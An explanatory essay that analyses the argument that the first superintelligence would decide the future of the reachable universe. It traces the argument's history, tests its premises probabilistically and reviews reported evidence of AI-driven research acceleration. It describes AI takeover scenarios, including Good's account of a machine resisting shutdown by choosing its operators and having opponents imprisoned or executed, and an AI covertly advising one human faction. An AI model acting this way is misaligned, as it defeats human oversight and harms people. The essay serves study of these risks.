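# Would the first superintelligence be the one transition that decides the future and leaves biological life irrelevant?

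## What does the scenario claim?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain of interest. A chess engine does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A research team of copied human minds, running in software a thousand times faster than biological brains, probably would, because it could do a working year's research in about two hours.

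The scenario claims that the creation of the first superintelligence is a single decisive change, after which nothing biological organisms do affects what happens in the part of the universe reachable from Earth.

The scenario combines claims from separate lines of work on the intelligence explosion (rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI), the concentration of power in one agency, how long values can last, space settlement, and minds that run in computers. A writer can accept some of these claims and reject others. According to the publisher's summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, humanity's fate, including its survival, would depend on the goals of the superintelligence. This is close to one part of the scenario, which extends the idea from humans to every organism and to billions of galaxies.

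### The vocabulary

"Transition" here means a change in who or what determines long-run outcomes. The essay *The Choice Transition* suggests identifying one by asking which forces matter most in a good explanation of events. Ten billion years ago the answer would have been physics, ten million years ago evolution, and ten thousand years ago culture and the spread of ideas. Physics still operated after life began, but evolution explains dinosaurs better. The essay proposes that the next transition could be the point at which deliberate steering becomes strong enough to control which new forces emerge. It treats this as a process, like the Industrial Revolution, and allows that many choosers with different preferences might share the steering, or that AI systems might do it. The transition could therefore come thirty years after the first superintelligence is switched on, or never. The scenario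 requires that the arrival of the first superintelligence bring on the transition and that no later transition undo the result.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Great capability does not guarantee one. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7* that the world's copies of an AI system could together outperform all of humanity and still have no such advantage, because different owners might control different copies. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that domination can require much more than the ability to destroy.

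Readers in Grace's discussion group offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a smaller-scale example, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

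A successful bid for domination would produce a singleton, though one could also arise in other ways. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. Examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code might qualify if it spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and could enforce compliance. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom says that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and that many could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

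The speed of light limits how far a superintelligence's influence could spread. An event's future light cone, or "lightcone" for short, contains every point in space and time that a signal from the event could reach at the speed of light or slower. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant galaxies recede too fast for a signal sent now to reach them, whereas in a static universe the cone would eventually include every galaxy. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) proposes the name "affectable universe" for the finite region that a signal sent now can reach, which holds about 20 billion galaxies. Photons from today's television broadcasts will travel towards the edge of this region forever, though they will probably be too thinly spread for anyone to detect. Galaxies beyond the edge will never receive anything from Earth, whether humans or a superintelligence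 control it.

The last term is lock-in. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines it as an event that greatly narrows the realistic possibilities for some important feature of the long-run future, which was notably uncertain until then. Human extinction is one example. Lock-in can also happen without a ruler, if many independent groups send out settlers in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

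Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) instead defines lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this definition because it depends on which options each entity really has, and that is hard to judge when designers have built an entity to dislike certain changes. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that a definition based on impossibility would exclude some of the most important cases, in which the people in power could change course but never will. But "notable" uncertainty has no sharp boundary, so the uncertainty definition doesn't clearly separate lock-in from ordinary historical influence.

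### What "irrelevant" can mean

Biological life may be irrelevant in three senses. What organisms do may make no difference to long-run outcomes, organisms may be a tiny fraction of all minds, or their welfare may be a small part of the total that matters morally. The scenario as stated concerns the first sense, influence. Claims about number or moral weight need their own arguments, though it is easy to assume they follow.

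A larger population doesn't necessarily have more influence. Ants vastly outnumber humans but play no part in deciding climate policy. A larger population also doesn't necessarily matter more morally. Suppose trillions of digital minds (minds implemented in computers) exist alongside ten billion humans but have no experiences. The humans would be a tiny fraction of the population, but on the view that only experience matters morally, they would account for nearly all the welfare. If the digital minds do have experiences, the humans' share of welfare could be minute.

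Biological life could become irrelevant without going extinct. Gorillas are still alive, but Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* that their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Human extinction would not by itself make biological life irrelevant either, because another species could later regain the lost influence. *Persistent Path-Dependence* puts the chance at more than 50 per cent that, if humans died out but most other mammals did not, some other species would eventually develop the intelligence and technology to rebuild civilisation. That figure is a personal judgement with no record of past cases behind it, but the distinction between human extinction and irrelevance does not depend on it.

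An AI takeover is different because, according to the same essay, an AI that had disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. That civilisation would then hold the resources of space, and a new biological civilisation might never get its chance. The scenario therefore depends less on whether humans survive than on whether something else holds the power to decide the future.

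### A test for influence

Whether organisms are few is a matter of counting. Whether they have influence is harder to settle, because people can be busy, free and politically active without altering anything on the scale of galaxies. A test helps. Take some time after the transition, and consider any two courses of action, *a* and *b*, that organisms could then take. Let *o* be any long-run outcome. Organisms lack influence if, for every choice of *a*, *b* and *o*,

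P(*o* | *a*) ≈ P(*o* | *b*).

In words: the probabilities of the long-run outcomes are nearly the same whatever organisms do.

For example, people might want half of all reachable galaxies to stay unsettled forever. Before the transition, a worldwide human campaign for this might raise its probability from, say, 10 per cent to 30 per cent. Humans have lost their influence if the same campaign after the transition would leave the probability at 10 per cent, and if no other human effort would change the probability of any long-run outcome.

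The probabilities cannot be anyone's private guesses, because then organisms would lose influence whenever an observer became more pessimistic. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman face the same problem in defining stability, and their solution also works here. They use a "pseudo-objective" probability, meaning the forecast of an observer who had watched the trajectories of millions of civilisations like ours but still had to treat things like the weather as random. No one has access to such a forecast, but it gives people something definite to disagree about.

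Influence here means influence over large outcomes. After the transition, people might still choose their mayors, their spouses and the height of their buildings, and these choices would make real differences to their lives. But they would count as influence only if they changed what happens to the affectable universe.

Lack of influence is also different from lock-in, and either can occur without the other. If several superintelligences were competing over whose goals would prevail, and any of them might win but no organism could affect the contest, the future would be open but organisms would have no influence over it. Finnveden and his co-authors describe an institution that is stable against everything except certain people's decisions. If those people are biological humans, they keep a great deal of influence over a world in which almost everything else has settled.

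One awkward case is a human ruler who commands loyal AI systems and will never change his mind. The hyper-informed observer can predict the long-run future with confidence, so lock-in has occurred. But the ruler still has influence, because a different order from him would produce a different future. He is a biological organism, so the scenario has not come true as long as he can still give that order. The test therefore has to cover what organisms *could* do, including things they almost certainly will not do. This brings back some of the trouble with Ord's definition, since someone must say which actions are really open to the ruler, but an account of influence can hardly avoid that.

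### Three possible worlds

In one world, humans are extinct and a superintelligence survives. Humans then have no further influence, no population and no continuing welfare, so every meaning of "irrelevant" applies to them at once. This is perhaps why discussions of extinction so often fail to distinguish the meanings. The humans who built the superintelligence may still have shaped everything that followed, but the test concerns only what organisms do after the transition.

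In another version of the scenario, humans live on Earth as a protected population. They live in better conditions than gorillas do now, but like gorillas they have no influence over the future. If the superintelligence fills other star systems with digital minds, humans are also a small minority, and their relative moral weight depends on whether those minds have experiences that matter. Human life might be very good, and it might look normal. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton could make itself almost undetectable in daily life and act only to enforce certain background conditions. People could then hold elections and argue about the future of the species without knowing that their arguments no longer affected it.

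The remaining world complicates the scenario most. In it, humans have no power, but a superintelligence carries out their values across the affectable universe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an advanced AI system could preserve the goal of always doing "what some particular group of humans would have wanted". Whether the humans in this world have influence depends on how the system consults them. If it tracks their current wishes, and would change course when they changed their minds, their deliberations still alter the outcome, so they pass the test and are more like owners than gorillas. If it instead works from a fixed record of their values, made at or before the transition, those values still decide what happens to billions of galaxies, but the humans have lost all their influence because nothing they think or do afterwards makes any difference.

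In this last world, humanity's values would determine the number of organisms and their moral weight. If humanity wanted to spread living people and forests from star to star, it might get that, and organisms could end up numerous and carry much moral weight without any control over events. If it preferred to create digital minds, organisms might end up a small minority.

So the loss of biological influence is not bad by definition. It could let decent values outlast the people who held them. It could also preserve the values of one dictator or one sect, or of a well-meaning generation with a serious moral blind spot that nobody afterwards has the power to correct.

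### What happens, and what to work on

Everything so far is part of a descriptive claim that one event settles the future. The practical claim that only work on that event matters does not follow without further premises.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines a related claim, Bostrom's principle that people who care impartially about the long term should make it their sole priority to reduce existential risks, which are those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The paper argues that this exclusive focus would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, with little in between. The same reasoning applies to a single decisive transition. If the transition can only go right or wrong, all that matters is the chance that it goes right, but if it can lead to many futures of very different value, influencing which tolerable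 future comes about may matter as much as avoiding disaster. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, adds that people could influence what gets locked in, when, and whether lock-in happens at all.

The practical claim rules out very little if all of this counts as work on the event, as a defender could argue. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends attention to the rules for claiming resources in space, because the first country or company to seize those within the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority. That is very different from making the first superintelligence safe, which is what most people would take "work on that event" to mean.

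Doubts about the descriptive claim are a separate matter. *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the variance in the value of the future (roughly, the uncertainty about how well things will go) will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This estimate is again a judgement rather than a measurement, but it implies that much will remain unsettled even after a century that may well include superintelligence. Someone who accepted it could still devote all their effort to the first superintelligence if they thought the other decisive events were too far off for anyone alive now to affect.

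## How does the argument run, and who put it forward?

For one machine to settle the future of billions of galaxies, several separate things have to be true. The argument has six premises:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. The first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, including other AI systems.
3. It uses that advantage to prevent rivals, and so becomes a singleton.
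4. Its goals persist.
5. It or its copies spread through the affectable universe.
6. Organisms then neither steer events nor form a significant share of what exists.

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given. Premise 5, for example, means that the first superintelligence or its copies will settle other galaxies, with the goals it started with and with nobody able to compete. This is a stronger claim than that somebody from Earth will settle them.

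Different people supplied these premises over several decades, usually while working on another question. The statistician I. J. Good wanted to know how to build a machine cleverer than any human. The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast what robots would do once they surpassed their makers, and the historian Steven Dick asked what kind of extraterrestrials astronomers should look for. None of the three argued for all six premises, and Moravec expected a future that contradicts at least two of them.

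### The intelligence explosion

People worried about losing the world to machines long before the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) collects early arguments of this kind, starting with Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Butler thought this would happen because people kept improving their machines. In the late 1940s John von Neumann suggested how machines might take over the improving. He argued that a machine below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than itself, but that above that level each machine can build a more complex one, and the process can become explosive.

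Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, applied similar reasoning to intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than humans could, and that machine could design one better still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge later quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his reasoning about design doesn't depend on it.

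Good's reasoning supports only part of premise 2. It explains why a machine might pull far ahead of humans, but a decisive strategic advantage also requires a lead over other machines. If another laboratory finished an ultraintelligent machine a month later, the same reasoning would apply to that machine. Whether a month's lead would be enough depends on how fast the intelligence explosion happens, which Good does not establish.

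He also said the machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He offered no theory of what goals later machines would have or how they would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them and he saw no way to guess their principles.

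By 1970 Good was taking loss of control more seriously. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he explains why people might be unable to switch the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed, and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. Good also imagined that humans might die out and leave behind a complex society of machines with no consciousness. He gave such a world a value of zero, which he thought better than a society in which most people are miserable.

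Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added that the change would be fast. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and thought the human era might be over a month or two after it arrived, or even a day or two. He reasoned that humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test ideas in their heads, without waiting to see which animals survive. Machines that ran such tests at much higher speeds would, he argued, leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still come true.

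He also supported premise 1 by arguing that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a government which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. But this argument counts against premise 2, because if competition is too fierce for any law to stop, the leading project probably has others close behind it. A defender of the whole scenario has to show both that nobody can stop the race and that the explosion would be so fast that even a small lead would be decisive.

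Vinge left open whether the first superintelligence would be a machine, and he did not claim that one machine would win. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, large networks might do so together with their users, people might do so through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building AI from scratch. If the biologists succeeded first, the first superintelligence would be an organism, and one kind of biological life would have more influence than any has ever had. He also allowed that superintelligence might never arrive, for instance if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believe.

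### Replacement and expansion

Moravec's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a single leading system. In passages from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, collected on organism.earth, he describes humans as having two inheritances, one genetic and one cultural. People store culture in nervous systems, libraries and computers, but so far it has needed living humans to maintain it and pass it on. Once machines can handle their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. Moravec calls this a genetic takeover and says that human DNA will then be "out of a job".

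This argument supports the part of premise 6 about steering events and does not rely on premises 2, 3 or 4. Thousands of companies could bring about the takeover by automating one task after another, without any of them ever leading the world. Moravec also did not expect goals to stay fixed. He thought any mind hoping for immortality would have to adapt constantly "from the inside".

Nine years later, in *The Senses Have no Future*, Moravec (1997) described how the machines would spread. He imagines robots racing one another to claim territory in space. Behind the frontier, established robots hem each other in and compete by force, threats and persuasion. One robot might send another a gift of useful information, subtly slanted to win the recipient over to the sender's purposes. To keep up, each robot turns more of its matter into computing hardware, until thinking has replaced nearly all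 physical activity and the whole region becomes "a bubble of Mind expanding at near lightspeed". Earth can hardly escape, because the robots that have been defending it cannot stop a wave that subverts the material they are made of. They may carry on as simulations, defending a simulated Earth with simulated humans on it. In a 1995 prediction archived by Elon University, Moravec doubted that humanity would "last long under these conditions".

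So Moravec accepted versions of premises 5 and 6 but rejected premise 3. He expected no single robot to win, because distance and incompatible ways of thinking would keep minds separate and a kind of Darwinian evolution would continue. Such a future might leave organisms as powerless as a singleton would, but the first robot's goals would not necessarily survive in it.

He also thought that humans could stay in charge long after machines had overtaken them. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he describes people around the middle of the twenty-first century living on taxes from fully automated companies. Only humans can vote, and they write laws directly into the companies' software. Anti-trust rules force any company that grows too large to split into competitors, and law-abiding companies combine to suppress rogue ones. In this scenario, superhuman machines arrive well before biological life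 loses its influence, and the rules are meant to prevent a singleton. The rules might not hold, and Moravec expected activities elsewhere in the solar system to threaten Earth.

In *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI*, Dick (2003) suggests that "we may in fact live in a postbiological universe", in which artificial intelligence has succeeded biological intelligence. According to his Intelligence Principle, cultures evolve mainly because their members work to preserve and increase their knowledge and intelligence, and they will increase intelligence wherever they can. If machines can think better than brains, civilisations that last long enough will tend to become machine civilisations.

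The principle describes a tendency across many civilisations over long periods, and gives no reason to expect one decisive event or one surviving agent. Dick later acknowledged that his argument lacks deductive rigour and assumes that extraterrestrials exist. If they do, premises 3 and 5 are harder to defend, because a superintelligence from Earth might reach distant galaxies and find that older machine civilisations already hold them.

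A civilisation devoted to intelligence might not even want to expand everywhere. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, start from Dick's principle and add the physics of heat. The largest amount of information, in bits, that a computer can process with energy *E* at temperature *T* is

*I*max = *E* / (*k* *T* ln 2),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature doubles the computing that each unit of energy can buy. A computer at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, could in principle do a hundred times as much with the same energy as one at 300 kelvin, which is a warm day on Earth. Ćirković and Bradbury infer that advanced civilisations would migrate towards the cold outer parts of their galaxies, though not too far, because matter becomes scarce there. They think that territoriality and the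 drive to expand, which biology instilled, would lose their relevance, and that a civilisation of this kind need not abandon biology at all.

Their argument doesn't refute premise 5. A superintelligence could want more matter as well as colder computers, and one with a goal unrelated to computing might want every galaxy it could reach. But premise 5 needs a claim about the superintelligence's goals, because greater intelligence doesn't by itself lead to settlement everywhere.

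### A single winner

In 1966, a year after Good's paper, a writer named Cade argued in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly rise to world domination. A government that restricted the machine's information would get worse advice, while one that gave it everything would in effect hand over control. Every other major nation would have to do the same or submit to those that had. The process would end in "a single supreme central authority". In this scenario, humans lose their influence through a series of decisions by their own governments that seem sensible, and the machine doesn't need to attack anyone.

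Bostrom explained most explicitly how a technological lead could be used to prevent rivals and make one agency's control permanent. He says an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies its own security depends on. The resulting singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

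He also explains why premise 3 would make premise 4 more likely. When one country among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people that a better life is possible. A singleton has no neighbours, so nothing outside it will correct it if it goes wrong.

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, a single world order. He thinks this is more likely true than not, and cites as evidence the long growth of human organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Extending that trend to a singleton is a guess based on one planet's history, and he notes that some technologies work against it, such as cryptography, which makes strong central control harder. War might make a singleton more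 likely, since governments founded both the League of Nations and the United Nations after world wars.

The hypothesis is much weaker than the scenario. It includes no date, and a singleton could grow out of treaties without any superintelligence. The singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. Bostrom (1998) had already written in a mailing-list post that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind" and could contain many independent human minds. Organisms could therefore live in a singleton and hold all the influence in it.

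In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined more of the premises than any of these earlier writers. He argues that the first superintelligence might shape the future of Earth-originating life, might have goals quite unlike human ones, and would probably have reasons to keep acquiring resources. But he presents this as a serious danger, not a certainty, and also discusses at length what might happen if several superintelligences coexisted.

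Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued hardest for premise 2. In his essays of the 2000s, and in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world could not catch up. Hanson expected many projects to share the gains. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with something like present methods and understanding would kill everyone. They do not claim that nobody could ever build a safe one.

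Some contributors to online forums state premises 2 and 3 in a very strong form. They argue that light could circle the Earth in about 0.13 seconds, so a superintelligence might need only minutes or hours to take control of the planet. Two groups are very unlikely to create superintelligences independently within the same hour, they add, so the first one would have time to prevent all the others and decide the future.

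Much of the disagreement over this argument comes from different meanings of "superintelligence". Its proponents may mean a system whose thinking is close to the best that physics allows, while their critics mean one that is merely far better than humans. Critics describe a future in which a leading company automates AI research around 2030 and its competitors do the same a year later. By 2035, several groups own strongly superhuman systems that follow their owners' orders, and no one has conquered anything. A proponent can reply that this scenario ends before the decisive system arrives.

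The reply may be right, but it changes the argument. If "superintelligence" means a system able to take over the world within hours, premise 2 is nearly true by definition. But the first such system may arrive years after the first strongly superhuman one, when many powerful AI systems are already monitoring for threats. If the word means only a strongly superhuman system, premise 1 is easier to believe, but premise 2 is much harder to believe. The argument is invalid if it uses the weaker meaning in premise 1 and the stronger one in premise 2.

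### Does the conclusion follow?

The conclusion follows easily from the six premises, because premise 6 already contains most of it. The other five don't by themselves give any reason to believe premise 6, since a superintelligence that satisfied all five could still act on the current wishes of living humans. Premise 6 needs separate support from some claim about what the superintelligence values and whether it takes instructions.

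How much of the chain matters depends on what "irrelevant" means. Organisms lose their influence only if something else settles the long-run outcomes or no organisms are left. This doesn't require a single leader, since five superintelligences could divide the galaxies by treaty without consulting any living thing. Goals don't have to persist either, because a superintelligence's goals could change every thousand years without organisms having any part in the changes. The universe doesn't have to be settled, since a superintelligence that stayed in the solar system and destroyed every departing spacecraft would leave organisms with no influence over other galaxies. Superintelligence isn't required either. Cade's competing governments might give up control to machines well short of it, and an asteroid that sterilised the planet would end the influence of all life on Earth without any AI.

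A very large number of digital minds would be enough to make organisms relatively few. Humans could create these minds deliberately and go on governing them. Expansion into space would increase their number, but it doesn't depend on a singleton. Bostrom cites a model in which Hanson predicts that competing settlers would race to colonise space and burn up its resources if there were no singleton.

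The claim that biological life would have little moral weight also requires that the digital minds matter morally, which is not among the six premises. Good's machines would not meet this requirement because they are unconscious.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 make the change a *single* one and tie it to the *first* superintelligence. If the first system gains no decisive lead, the fifth or the fiftieth may matter just as much. If its goals drift, or an alien civilisation overpowers it, later events may settle the future again. Refuting premise 2 therefore defeats the claim that the first superintelligence decides everything, but organisms may still lose all influence. Moravec tried to show that machines will eventually replace biological life, but even if he succeeded, that would not show that the first superintelligence will be the cause.

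### How likely is the whole chain?

A chain of likely premises can have an unlikely conclusion. Suppose someone gives each of the six premises an 85 per cent chance of being true, assuming that all the earlier ones are. The probability that they are all true is then

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5) = 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38,

or about 38 per cent. At 70 per cent each it falls to about 12 per cent. Someone who rates the premises equally and thinks the whole chain more likely than not has to give each of them at least 89 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how much confidence the full scenario demands.

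The same arithmetic can make almost any prediction look unlikely. If a sceptic splits each of the six premises in two and again assigns 85 per cent to every step, the combined probability is about 14 per cent. If a believer merges the six into three and assigns 85 per cent to each, it is 61 per cent. The results differ only because the lists differ in length. A consistent forecaster would raise the individual figures after splitting a premise, because two halves with a combined chance of 85 per cent must average about 92 per cent. People who pick a modest-sounding number for every step rarely make this correction.

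The product also measures only one route. Let *C* be the claim that organisms lose their influence. Its total probability is

P(*C*) = P(chain) + P(no chain) × P(*C* | no chain).

Suppose the chain has a 38 per cent chance, and that if it fails there is still a 40 per cent chance that organisms lose their influence some other way, perhaps to a group of superintelligences that share power. The total is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.40, or about 63 per cent. With the more sceptical 12 per cent for the chain, the total is about 47 per cent. So even if 12 per cent is a good estimate of the chance that the first superintelligence alone takes control for good, it could be far too low for the chance that organisms lose their influence.

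Conditional probabilities are also easy to get wrong. If someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of superintelligence, a 50 per cent chance that the first one would gain a decisive advantage, and a 90 per cent chance that it would then prevent rivals, the three premises together have a probability of about 41 per cent. Another person with the same opinions might estimate each premise without assuming the earlier ones. Those estimates would be 90, 45 and 41 per cent, and multiplying them would give 16 per cent, which is too low because it counts the doubt about superintelligence three times and the doubt about the decisive advantage twice.

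People can also make the opposite mistake of treating the later steps as almost certain because each step leads naturally to the next. The later steps may depend on *how* the earlier ones came true. Suppose the most likely way for one system to get far ahead is that the major governments agree to build it together and forbid all others. Premises 2 and 3 would then be true because humans had cooperated, and people who had managed to cooperate would have a better chance than most of keeping the system under their control. In that case, learning that the first superintelligence had no rivals would be a reason to think premise 6 less likely.

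## Would the first superintelligence get too far ahead to be caught?

A project can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it improves faster than its rivals can follow, so premise 2 depends first on speed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort each further improvement takes. Human researchers supply nearly all the effort at first. Once the system can do AI research, its own intelligence, *I*, adds to the effort.

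Suppose the system does all the research, with an effort proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, where *k* is a constant, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the greater effort only makes up for the greater difficulty, and intelligence grows by the same amount every month. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. No real system could do that, but one that followed the curve for a while might improve enormously before it ran short of chips or electricity.

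Bostrom calls the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. He thought a takeoff lasting hours or days would probably leave one project alone in front, while one lasting decades would probably produce several powerful projects. In his formula, the speed of the takeoff is the effort put into improving the AI divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. The formula doesn't predict how long a takeoff will last, because some value of recalcitrance will make it fit any history of AI. To make a prediction, someone has to measure how quickly the research gets harder.

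### When does AI research speed itself up?

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden model what might happen after AI systems fully automate AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. The model builds on earlier work for Forethought by Davidson and Daniel Eth. In the model, the explosion's size depends on how much progress speeds up on the day of full automation, how far software is from the best possible, how much researchers working in parallel get in one another's way, and the returns to software research, *r*.

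The last of these is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. So each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one. The time it takes, compared with the last, is therefore

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

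If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *r* is 2, each takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, the next three would take about four, three and two months, and any number of doublings would fit into about 20 months. If *r* is one half, the doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months, and progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research. Good was therefore too quick to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

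Even when *r* exceeds 1, each round of improvement takes time, because someone has to train the new system before it can start work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but remains finite at every date, such as a system doubling its capability in the first month, quadrupling it in the second and multiplying it by eight in the third. Growth of that kind could still turn a small lead into a very large one.

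Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a more general condition. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This requires

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

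Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one per cent change in another. They set the first factor to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and on that scale the last factor is about 6.5. The middle factor then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

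Cunningham and colleagues apply this threshold to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and the economists think even this is too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. The economists conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

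The conclusion depends heavily on the first factor. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year, counting every stage of making a model. If research inputs only tripled, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, below the 9 per cent they found. Research inputs have probably grown faster than that, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI, for instance, reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the companies has the spending figures needed to settle this.

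An acceleration can also start and then stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, and further progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Systems might then become superhuman at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. The need for more chips to run experiments, or a shortage of good data, could also stall progress.

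### Evidence from inside a leading company

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses benchmark results for models that Anthropic had not released. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for this overall estimate. Anthropic's own benchmark index implied a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

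METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It found that growth in computing power did not explain the change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for AI improving AI.)

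There are good reasons for caution about both figures. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to verify, so they may exaggerate how much the models improved at other things, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

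Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and judged that the threshold had not been crossed. In August it said in a public report that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's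 early-warning threshold.

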